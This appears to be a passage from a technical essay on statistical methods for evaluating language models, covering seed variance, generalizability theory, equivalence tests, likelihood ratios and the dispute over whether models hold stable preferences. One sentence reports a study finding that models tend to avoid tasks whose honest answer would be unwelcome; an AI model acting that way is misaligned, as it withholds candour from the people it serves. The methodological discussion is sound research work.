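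Scores vary less from run to run on larger tests. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sampled five runs at temperature 1.0 on sets of 254 to 300 questions, and most standard deviations were 2 points or less. Ten times as many questions should cut the noise by a factor of about 3.2, so noise of 5.5 points on a 30-problem test would fall to 1.7 points.

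Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, averaged 64 samples per question for four reasoning models on three tests, then repeated the procedure. The two averages never differed by more than 1.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the repeats differed by at most 0.7 points, but changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Averaging removed nearly all the sampling noise but not the effect of layout.

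Eight of the twelve differences between repeats were 0.1 points or less. Scores from independent samples on a 30-problem test would typically differ by almost a point, so some of the repeats may have reused the same random draws.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran every question up to 16 times with the same seed. For the smallest model, the score stopped changing after the first run in 37 of 48 cases, because the later runs were copies of the first. Scores still differed widely from one seed to another. Averaging 16 runs therefore reduces noise only if the runs use different seeds.

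Wang shows that it is much better to estimate sampling noise by calculating the variance within each question and averaging over questions than by taking the standard deviation of the total scores from several runs. In a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on every question, the variance estimated from the five totals is typically off by about 70%, while the estimate from the individual questions is off by about 3%, even though both use the same responses.

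### Sampling seeds and training seeds

Wang's better method assumes that random variation on one question is unrelated to random variation on another. This is true for sampling seeds but not for *training seeds*, which set the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. An unlucky training run can make a model worse at many questions at once, and adding questions doesn't average that out.

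Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared training data and methods by the accuracy of a single trained model for each. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which controlled the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference between methods they had been trying to explain.

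The study describes training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which it puts at ±3.4 points. "Sampling" here refers to the choice of 1,000 test questions. All the models used greedy decoding, so the study did not measure variation between decoding seeds. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, while the standard deviation between training runs is 4.4 points. But a standard deviation estimated from only three runs is very imprecise. Assuming a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points.

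The scores also look more like two models succeeding and one failing than like ordinary random variation. The weakest model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its lower score may come from formatting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 training runs per method to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 to detect an effect half that size.

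All three models, however, reasoned in Greek, which the original models had not done in any of 1,000 responses. This result supports a claim about the training method, because it recurred when the researchers repeated the training.

Rerunning one model with many sampling seeds can't support the claim that a certain kind of training produces cautious models, since every run uses the same weights. Even if the model refuses a request in 500 of 500 runs, another model trained on the same data with the same method might comply. This possibility matters to a researcher drawing conclusions about the training, but a customer who will use only the tested version can ignore it.

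The training seed matters more on some tests than on others. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. More pairs differed significantly than chance would produce on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completions.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educational researchers have long dealt with several sources of variation at once. A student's essay grade, for example, depends on the student, the topic and the person who marks it. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* for such cases in a 1972 book. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with a hypothetical writing test.

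The theory calls each source of variation, such as topics or raters, a *facet*. In a first study, many students write on several topics, several raters mark every essay, and researchers estimate how much variance comes from each source. In Brennan's example, real differences between students have a variance of 0.25. The student-by-topic component is 0.15, which means some students do better on one topic and others on another. The student-by-rater component is 0.04, and everything else that can change the ranking of students adds 0.12.

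The tester then states which conditions the result should generalize to. A student's average over all of those conditions is the *universe score*. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in students' average grades that comes from differences in their universe scores:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{universe}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{universe}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Averaging divides each error component by the number of conditions it involves. With three topics and two raters, the components shrink to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, and the coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. If the tester cares only about those three topics, the 0.05 from a student's advantage on them counts toward the universe score instead of error, and the coefficient rises to 0.30/0.34, or 0.88. This higher coefficient comes from the same grades but applies only to those three topics.

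The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose several models take a test of caution, and a study finds these variance components:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 4 |
| Model by wording | 3 |
| Model by template | 1 |
| Sampling seed | 0.2 |

An evaluator who uses one wording and one template and varies only the seed can't distinguish the first three components. They all look like stable differences between models, so the calculated reliability is 8/8.2, or 0.98. If the claim should hold for other wordings and templates, only the component of 4 counts as real, and the coefficient is 4/8.2, or 0.49. If every user will get the same template, the claim only has to generalize over wordings, and the coefficient is 5/8.2, or 0.61.

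The components also predict what more testing would achieve. Each design below is meant to generalize over both wording and template:

| Runs per model | Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 wording, 1 template | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 seeds, 1 wording, 1 template | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 wordings, 1 template | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 wordings, each in 2 templates | 0.78 |
| 50 | 10 wordings, each in 5 templates | 0.89 |

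Ten seeds add almost nothing, because they divide a component that was already small.

The coefficient is a limited measure of a disposition because it describes how well a test distinguishes between models. It can be low simply because the models are alike, even if the test measures each one precisely. It also ignores any effect that a wording has on all models equally. If a gentle phrasing makes every model refuse 20 points less often, their order stays the same, but a claim that one of them refuses 90% of such requests is wrong. For claims about absolute levels, Brennan gives a second index that counts these shared effects as errors. In the writing example, this index is 0.68, while the coefficient is 0.74. For a claim about a single model, the spread of its results across wordings is more informative than either index.

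### Measured shares of the variance

In real evaluations, the share that comes from sampling depends on the task and on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divided the variance in models' answers to creative tasks:

| Score | Prompt | Choice of model | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 36% | 41% | 11% |
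| Fluency | 4% | 51% | 34% |

Testing stability across seeds would cover a good part of the variation in fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, but would leave most of the variation in originality untested.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied generalizability theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three language models judged 141 responses from four others. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. Repeated runs and the overall effect of wording each contributed less than 0.5%. These low figures are little evidence of how stable the tested models are, because Messing held their responses fixed and varied the wording, temperature and repeats of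 the judging.

In a second analysis, models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which can be scored without a judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the uncertainty, and all wording effects combined made up 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off before they gave an answer. Including that wording and scoring the incomplete responses as wrong would raise the share due to wording to 70%. Excluding it is reasonable because it changes the task, but a finding that wording has little effect can depend heavily on which wordings the evaluator includes.

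Ignoring variation from sources such as the judge and the prompt does more harm as a test grows. Using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Messing simulated 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt. Messing concludes that intervals based only on reruns are lower bounds on the uncertainty. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a command line, such intervals separated 4 of 16 neighboring pairs of models. None remained separate after Messing also counted variation between tasks and between scaffolds.

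Results can be even less general across safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured five models with four scaffolds and four benchmarks and estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.25. About 59% of the random variance came from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. With only five models, the coefficient's 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the study can't determine whether the rankings generalize poorly or well. It does show that a precise score on one benchmark is little evidence of how models would rank on others.

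*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler design that most evaluators could run. For each question, it compares the standard deviation across ten seeds with one wording to the standard deviation across 30 wordings at temperature zero. If refusals leave fewer than two valid answers, it treats the spread across seeds as undefined, since a zero would look like perfect stability. The comparison is slightly uneven because greedy decoding can exaggerate the effect of wording. Using several seeds with every wording, all at the same temperature, would avoid this problem.

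In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also recommend using explicit statistical models to divide the variance in benchmark results. According to Messing, the report treats accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider pool of questions as separate quantities, each with its own uncertainty.

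### A factorial study

A *factorial* design tests every combination of several conditions, so researchers can estimate the conditions' effects separately. Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang (2026), in *Trait and Consistency Evaluation*, used one to look for stable traits in five models. They asked each model 45 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, in three prompt styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and an "adversarial" prompt that warned of possible traps. They ran each combination five times, always at temperature 1, and collected 10,125 responses in total.

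The same five models then rated every response from 0 to 10 for depth of reasoning and for originality, and the median rating became the response's score for each trait. Brom and colleagues conclude that depth is the more stable trait and less affected by random decoding. Part of their evidence is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was between 0.12 and 0.18 for depth and reached 0.54 for originality.

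| Model | Depth, mean ± standard deviation | Originality, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.95 ± 1.22 | 6.88 ± 1.32 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.23 ± 1.44 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.34 ± 1.03 | 6.47 ± 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.92 ± 1.34 | 6.18 ± 1.46 |
| Grok 3 mini | 8.26 ± 1.26 | 6.65 ± 1.16 |

The standard deviations for originality and depth are much closer than their coefficients of variation. Only GPT-4.1 nano varied far more in originality than in depth, and Grok 3 mini varied slightly less. Dividing by the mean makes originality look less stable because its scores are lower. The depth scores are also closer to their ceiling, which leaves them less room to vary upward.

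These standard deviations also combine differences between questions, prompt styles and runs, so they can't isolate the effect of decoding. The experiment's design would make this possible, because the five runs of one question in one style differ only in the random draw and the judges' ratings. Comparing averages across styles would show the effect of the prompt. Brom and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes became more accurate but less stable in their behavior under the adversarial prompt. That prompt asked for careful reasoning and added a fifth answer option, so the higher accuracy might come from the instructions.

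### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between two temperatures doesn't show that temperature has no effect, though evaluators often draw that conclusion. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. Data from a small or noisy test would rarely be surprising under that assumption, so the test will usually find no significant difference even if the true difference is large.

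Miller's paper includes a made-up comparison of two models on 164 coding problems. One scores 3.1 points lower, with a 95% interval from 7.2 points lower to 1.0 point higher. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of 7 points, so they don't show that the models perform equally well.

In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator assumes that a difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. With a 5% error rate for each direction, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

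Suppose a model refuses a request in 90% of runs at one temperature and 88% at another, and the evaluator has set a margin of 5 points.

| Runs at each temperature | 95% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.1 to 8.1 | No | −3.1 to 7.1 | Not established |
| 2,000 | 0.1 to 3.9 | Yes | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes |

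An evaluator with 200 runs would usually conclude that temperature has no effect, although a drop of 7 points is still possible. With 2,000 runs, the evaluator can establish that temperature has an effect but that it is smaller than the margin. This supports invariance much better than the 200-run result, even though the difference is statistically significant. Likewise, GYROval's finding of no significant differences would establish invariance only if the intervals also fell within a stated margin.

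The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on the consequences of an error. A margin of five percentage points may be acceptable for a refusal rate near 90%. But if a dangerous behavior occurs in 0.1% of runs, a tenfold increase to 1% would fall well within that margin, so the margin there should be a ratio or a far smaller difference.

A test over many questions needs fewer runs if the evaluator compares the two settings question by question. Easy questions tend to be easy at both temperatures, so their difficulty cancels out of the difference. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems. If the evaluator compares only total scores, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result. Pairing the questions and averaging several samples of each reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Comparing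 individual questions also shows any gains and losses that cancel out in the average.

### Saying what the reruns repeated

The study of influential words by Jiang and colleagues is a good example of accurate reporting. They take the prompt words that a model classifies as irrelevant, look for the one that most affects its response, then suppress that word inside the model and generate a new response. The main results come from a single greedy run for each combination of model, method and benchmark.

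In an appendix, the researchers sampled five runs of each combination at temperature 1.0. They kept the suppressed words from the original experiment, so only the generation of the final responses varied. They state that the results show "decoding stability" and do not amount to repeating the full procedure. The reruns did not test whether the method would pick the same words if, for instance, the question to the model about relevance were phrased differently.

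On grade-school math problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B by 8.9 points in the greedy run and by an average of 5.5 points in the sampled reruns. The reruns used a subset of the questions, which may explain part of the difference. In several other cases, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, or disappeared.

A label of this kind can list what varied and what stayed fixed in one sentence. Beacon's appendix presents its reruns as a test of "policy stability". Their label would be "accuracy at three temperatures on 75 fixed items under one system message".

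## When stability is evidence of a disposition

A stable result supports a claim about a disposition to the extent that the result is more probable if the disposition exists than if a rival explanation is true. If E is the result, D the disposition and R the rival, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favor of the disposition by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. In 1965, the philosopher Ian Hacking named the principle behind this comparison the law of likelihood.

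How strongly a result supports a disposition depends on the rival explanation. Suppose a model gives cautious advice in all of 50 runs. If the rival is that the model picks bold or cautious advice with equal probability, 50 cautious answers in a row have a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so the runs rule it out. Another rival is that the words "is it safe" in the prompt make an otherwise bold model cautious. The 50 answers are about as probable under this explanation as under a general disposition, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and another 500 runs with the same prompt would not change it.

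Mixtral's constant 96% in the Beacon check has this weakness, because every run included the system message against flattery.

### Checks that can fail independently

Evaluators often combine several checks, hoping that the ratios will multiply. For two results, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_1 \mid R)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, D)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, R)}$$

The likelihood ratio for the second check takes the result of the first as given. Suppose a model would pass each of two checks with probability 0.8 if it has the disposition, and with probability 0.2 if the rival explanation is true. If the results are independent under each explanation, the likelihood ratio for passing both checks is 0.64 to 0.04, or 16. If any model that passes the first check also passes the second, the ratio stays at 4.

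Scientists faced this problem long before language models. In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins pointed out that every mathematical model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications. Levins argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments and called it *robustness analysis*. Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be illusory, citing models of natural selection between groups. Those models all gave the result that such selection is weak, but they shared assumptions that made it look weak.

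In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober extended the objection, arguing that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than a fact about the world, and that Levins had not explained what makes two models independent. Jonah Schupbach later offered an answer that suits testing well. He proposed that a new check is relevantly different from earlier ones if it can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival that the earlier results did not rule out.

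If a model has given the same answer at three temperatures, testing a fourth can rule out almost none of the remaining alternative explanations. Swapping the order of the options is a more useful next check because it would show whether the model always picks the first one.

### Consistency and correct answers

Some researchers have measured what consistency predicts, usually by testing whether consistent answers are more often correct. Mehta ran agents built on four models on 200 trivia questions, ten times per question, at a temperature of 0.7. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model, on questions where an agent's ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where they followed four or more.

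Easy questions explain part of this gap, because they tend to produce both correct answers and short, similar searches. Among the questions that the four models mostly got right, the gap shrank to 17 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11 for Llama 3.1 70B and 7 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta measured difficulty by the four models' average success, which includes the model under study, so adjusting for difficulty may also have removed some of the real association.

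We can roughly calculate the likelihood ratio from Mehta's counts, leaving out questions with exactly three action sequences. Claude was consistent on 87% of the questions it usually got right and 65% of those it usually got wrong, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio was 1.4 for Llama, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Gemini. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

Agreement between runs can still be useful. For three of the models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% to 88% but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy hardly improved. Taking a majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because an agent that starts with a bad search often makes the same mistake again.

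Mehta also found evidence that models that are more consistent on one task are more consistent on another. The four models had the same ranking for how much their number of steps varied between runs on trivia questions and on 50 software problems. The two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, so the result is suggestive. It supports the claim that a model can be disposed to act consistently, but not that it is disposed to act in any particular way.

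In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 open models multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted an answer as consistent if at least nine of the ten runs agreed. They describe this standard as equivalent to 99% consistency, but a model that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time would meet it on 74% of questions.

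At a temperature of 0.3, most of the small models were consistent on 50% to 80% of general-knowledge questions, and three larger ones on 96% to 99%. The study sorted the questions by whether the most common answer was right, and its percentages give these approximate ratios:

| Model and test | T | Consistent when right | Consistent when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general knowledge | 0.3 | 89% | 61% | 1.5 |
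| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general knowledge | 1.0 | 67% | 19% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 0.3 | 99% | 95% | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 1.0 | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, general knowledge | 1.0 | 99% | 94% | 1.05 |
| BioMistral 7B, medical exam | 0.3 | 68% | 78% | 0.9 |
| BioMistral 7B, medical exam | 1.0 | 22% | 41% | 0.5 |

The larger models are so consistent that their consistency is of almost no use in predicting whether they are right. For the two Llama models, the ratio rises with temperature, because only answers with a wide probability gap stay consistent at high temperatures, and those answers are more often correct. BioMistral, by contrast, repeated itself more on the questions it got wrong, as a model might if it tended to choose certain letters.

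The study also bears on the puzzle of Mixtral in Beacon. Mixtral was consistent on 98% of the general-knowledge questions even at a temperature of 1.0. According to the longer version of the paper, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the researchers ran it on their own hardware and took the answer from the first few tokens. An ignored setting is therefore an unlikely explanation. Since Beacon also asked for a single letter, wide probability gaps may explain much of Mixtral's stability there. (Mixtral's overall accuracy did have a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. One failed run in ten could have caused that, and the nine-of-ten standard would have ignored it.)

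### Errors that repeat

A common method for detecting false statements assumes that a model's answers to a question will vary if it lacks the relevant knowledge. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested a version called *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Ten answers split evenly among five birth years have an entropy of 2.3 bits, a sign that the answers are guesses.

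Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. If the model gives the same answer every time, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the method can't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer.

Repeated errors are common. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models give some false answers with high certainty, and that these answers recur in different settings. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of the errors models make despite encoding the correct answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

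Evaluators can easily confuse evidence that a model will repeat an answer with evidence that the answer is right. If a model names the same wrong year in 50 of 50 runs, an evaluator can predict with some confidence that it will name that year again when given the same prompt. But the model might give the right year if the question were asked in another form, so the runs don't show that it lacks the right answer.

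### The dispute over stable preferences

A preference, unlike a birth year, has no correct answer to check. The case for stable preferences in language models rests largely on *Utility Engineering*, which asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers fitted a numerical utility to each outcome and tested how well the utilities accounted for the choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

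The paper also tested whether the utilities depended on how the researchers obtained them. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities measured at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. This adds little evidence, since a wide probability gap would produce the same result whatever caused the gap. The other checks are stronger. The utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the option labels, or placed the questions after long software logs. Translation replaces nearly every token in the prompt, so an accidental effect of English wording would probably disappear.

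In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged one of the paper's best-known findings, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. They had GPT-4o rate pairs of countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. On the four-point scale it rated the countries unequally, as in the original study. On the five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair.

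The critics rightly conclude that the apparent bias depends on the format, but the neutral answers don't show that the lean is absent. A person who picks tea over coffee 60% of the time may also tick "no preference" on a survey. The results fit two narrower dispositions, one to lean toward certain countries when the format requires a choice and another to declare all lives equal when the format allows it. A system that ranks aid requests would have to make such choices, while a chatbot could usually decline.

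Khan and colleagues found format effects in other areas too. At temperature zero, reversing the order of a survey's answer options or asking for a number instead of the option's text often moved models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human data.

Several papers in 2026 tested how far the preferences extend. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, placed the choices inside a task. The model had to decide, for example, which of two countries has cooler people while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers compared the effect of this context with the effects of temperature and paraphrasing:

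| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |

The test used a 5% significance level, so about 5% of the comparisons would look significant even if nothing had changed. Temperature had no detectable effect beyond that, and the significant differences for three of the 30 paraphrases could also be due to chance. An evaluator who had tried only those two changes would have called the preferences stable.

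The same study repeated part of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes and five models. The overall rankings hardly depended on context, with an average correlation of 0.96. But context did affect the exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread would appear even if context had no effect, because it compares the extremes of five noisy estimates. Still, the findings are much better evidence for stable broad rankings than for stable exchange rates.

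Someone who thinks the model has stable preferences could reply that a model writing a Reddit post is predicting what such a post would contain. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in what the model infers the user wants. The distinction matters less for a claim about behavior, because the choice changes either way.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences respond sensibly to improvements. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For a medical treatment, the versions might run from slight relief to a full cure. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is paired with the same alternative. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it.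 The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%.

The standard is strict, because one dip in seven steps counts as a failure, and two nearly equal options could easily cause one. Chance would rarely meet it, since seven different win rates in random order would pass about once in 5,040 attempts. The models' choices therefore follow the value of the outcomes to a considerable degree, but with more reversals than a single fixed utility scale would allow.

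All of these studies record what a model says it would choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose one of two tasks and then begin it. The models' choices formed fairly consistent rankings, and all 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. But in the test with everyday questions, six models had a position bias so strong that they would pick the option in one position at least 76% of the time if the two options were otherwise equal. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and estimated the bias separately, which kept it out of the reported rankings.

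Preferences of this kind may not affect other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a favored outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). A direct appeal for effort raised the rate to 77%, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it.

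*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices in economic games only partly matched preferences fitted to their answers to direct questions. It used those preferences to predict choices in the final round, where no later moves could matter. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself.

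The two sides are partly arguing about different dispositions. There is good evidence that models tend to rank outcomes in a certain order when asked to choose between them. The evidence for fixed exchange rates between those outcomes is weaker, and Zhou and Ackerman's result counts against the idea that models work harder for the outcomes they favor.

### Why instability does not refute a probabilistic disposition

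*Utility Engineering* doesn't require a model to make the same choice every time. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. The other 24% is part of the preference as the formula describes it.

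A mixed record can be strong evidence for such a disposition. Suppose a model either leans toward x, choosing it with probability 0.7, or has no leaning and chooses it with probability 0.5. If the model chooses x in 7 of 10 runs, the likelihood ratio is 2.3 in favor of the leaning. If it chooses x in 70 of 100 runs, the ratio is about 3,700. Choosing x in all 100 runs would count heavily against both hypotheses and suggest a much stronger leaning.

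A change in the rate is evidence against a probabilistic disposition. If a model is supposed to choose x 70% of the time whatever the wording, choosing x in 65 of 100 runs under a new wording fits the claim, but 40 is more than six standard errors below the expected 70. Without a stated rate or range, the claim is too easy to defend, because a supporter can attribute any failure to randomness.

### A worked case

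Suppose an evaluator offers a model two tasks, proofreading an essay (option A) and cleaning up a spreadsheet (option B). The model picks the essay in 100 of 100 runs at each of three temperatures, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model may prefer the essay task. It may have a position habit and pick whichever option comes first. Or there may be a template effect, in which the chat template and system message tilt the choice toward the essay. The three explanations make these predictions:

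| Check | Preference | Position habit | Template effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompt for temperature | Answers vary more at higher temperatures | Same | Same |
| Token probabilities | Wide gap in favor of A | Same | Same |
| Options swapped | Essay, now B | Spreadsheet, now A | Essay, now B |
| Reworded prompts, both orders | Essay | First option | Essay |
| Changed template | Essay | First option | Essay loses its lead |
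| Free-form answer | Essay | No clear favorite | Essay, in the original template |
| Actual choice of work | Essay | First task listed | Depends on the agent's template |

The evaluator first runs a positive control to check that the temperature setting works. This is worthwhile because in Mehta's study, Gemini 3 Pro initially repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, and varied normally only after Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. Here the control passes, which rules out one way the sweep could have been uninformative. But all three explanations predicted this result, so it doesn't favor any of them.

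At a temperature of 1, the model gives A a token probability of 99.95%, which corresponds to a logit gap of 7.6. With a gap that size, the model had a 95% chance of choosing A every time in 100 runs at that temperature, and a higher chance at the lower ones. This explains why the runs agreed, but the evaluator still doesn't know why the gap is so wide.

Next, the evaluator swaps the options, making the spreadsheet A and the essay B. The model picks the essay in nearly every run. The evaluator had put the probability of this result at 0.8 if the model prefers the essay, since the preference might be too weak to overcome a bias toward the first option. If the model has a position habit, the result still had a probability of 0.05, since the habit might depend on some detail of the prompt. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.05, or 16, in favor of the preference. This ratio applies to the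 overall pattern, so running the swapped prompt another hundred times wouldn't multiply the odds by 16 again. If the model had picked A, the probabilities would have been 0.2 and 0.95, a ratio of almost 5 in favor of the habit.

Swapping the order of the options can't separate a preference from a template effect, because both orders used the same template. The ten reworded prompts have the same limitation. They mainly test whether a phrase in the original question caused the choice, and the model chose the essay under nine of them.

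The evaluator then replaces the system message and changes the layout, and the model still picks the essay. This result had a probability of 0.7 if the model prefers the essay and 0.1 if the template caused the earlier choices. The 0.7 is well below 1 because an unfamiliar layout can disrupt a model's answers in general. For the same reason, a failure would have been weaker evidence against a preference than this success is for one.

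For the free-form check, the evaluator describes both tasks in a paragraph and asks the model what it would like to do, adding that it may say it doesn't mind. Of 100 responses, 70 name the essay, 25 accept either task and 5 name the spreadsheet. The preference remains, but the forced choice was partly responsible for the near-certainty in the letter test.

Finally, the evaluator gives the model both files in an agent program, lists them in random order, and lets it start on either one, much as Wang and colleagues did. The model starts with the essay in 80 of 100 sessions.

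Before the checks, the evaluator assigned a probability of 40% to the preference, 40% to the position habit, and 20% to the template effect. The next table shows how each result changes these probabilities. The middle columns give the probability of the result under each explanation, given the earlier results.

| Result | Preference | Habit | Template | Updated probabilities, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
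| 300 identical choices | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Control passes, wide token gap | same | same | same | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Essay wins after the swap | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 64%, 4%, 32% |
| Essay wins under nine of ten rewordings | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 66%, 1%, 33% |
| Essay wins in new templates | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 92%, 1%, 7% |
| Essay leads in free-form answers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 92%, 1%, 7% |
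| Agent usually starts the essay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 96%, under 1%, 3% |

The results of the 300 repeats are equally likely under every explanation in the table, so they give no reason to prefer one over another. They are overwhelming evidence against the idea that the model chooses at random, which nobody had proposed.

The probabilities are judgments, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones. If a position habit had a 0.2 chance of surviving the swap, for example, the ratio would be 4 instead of 16. Published rates of position bias in similar models would help narrow the range.

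The final 96% also depends on the assumption that one of the three explanations is correct. Every check used the same essay and spreadsheet, so a peculiarity of either file could have affected all the results. For example, if the essay is much shorter, the model may be choosing it for its length. The evaluator could test this by offering a long essay and a short spreadsheet.
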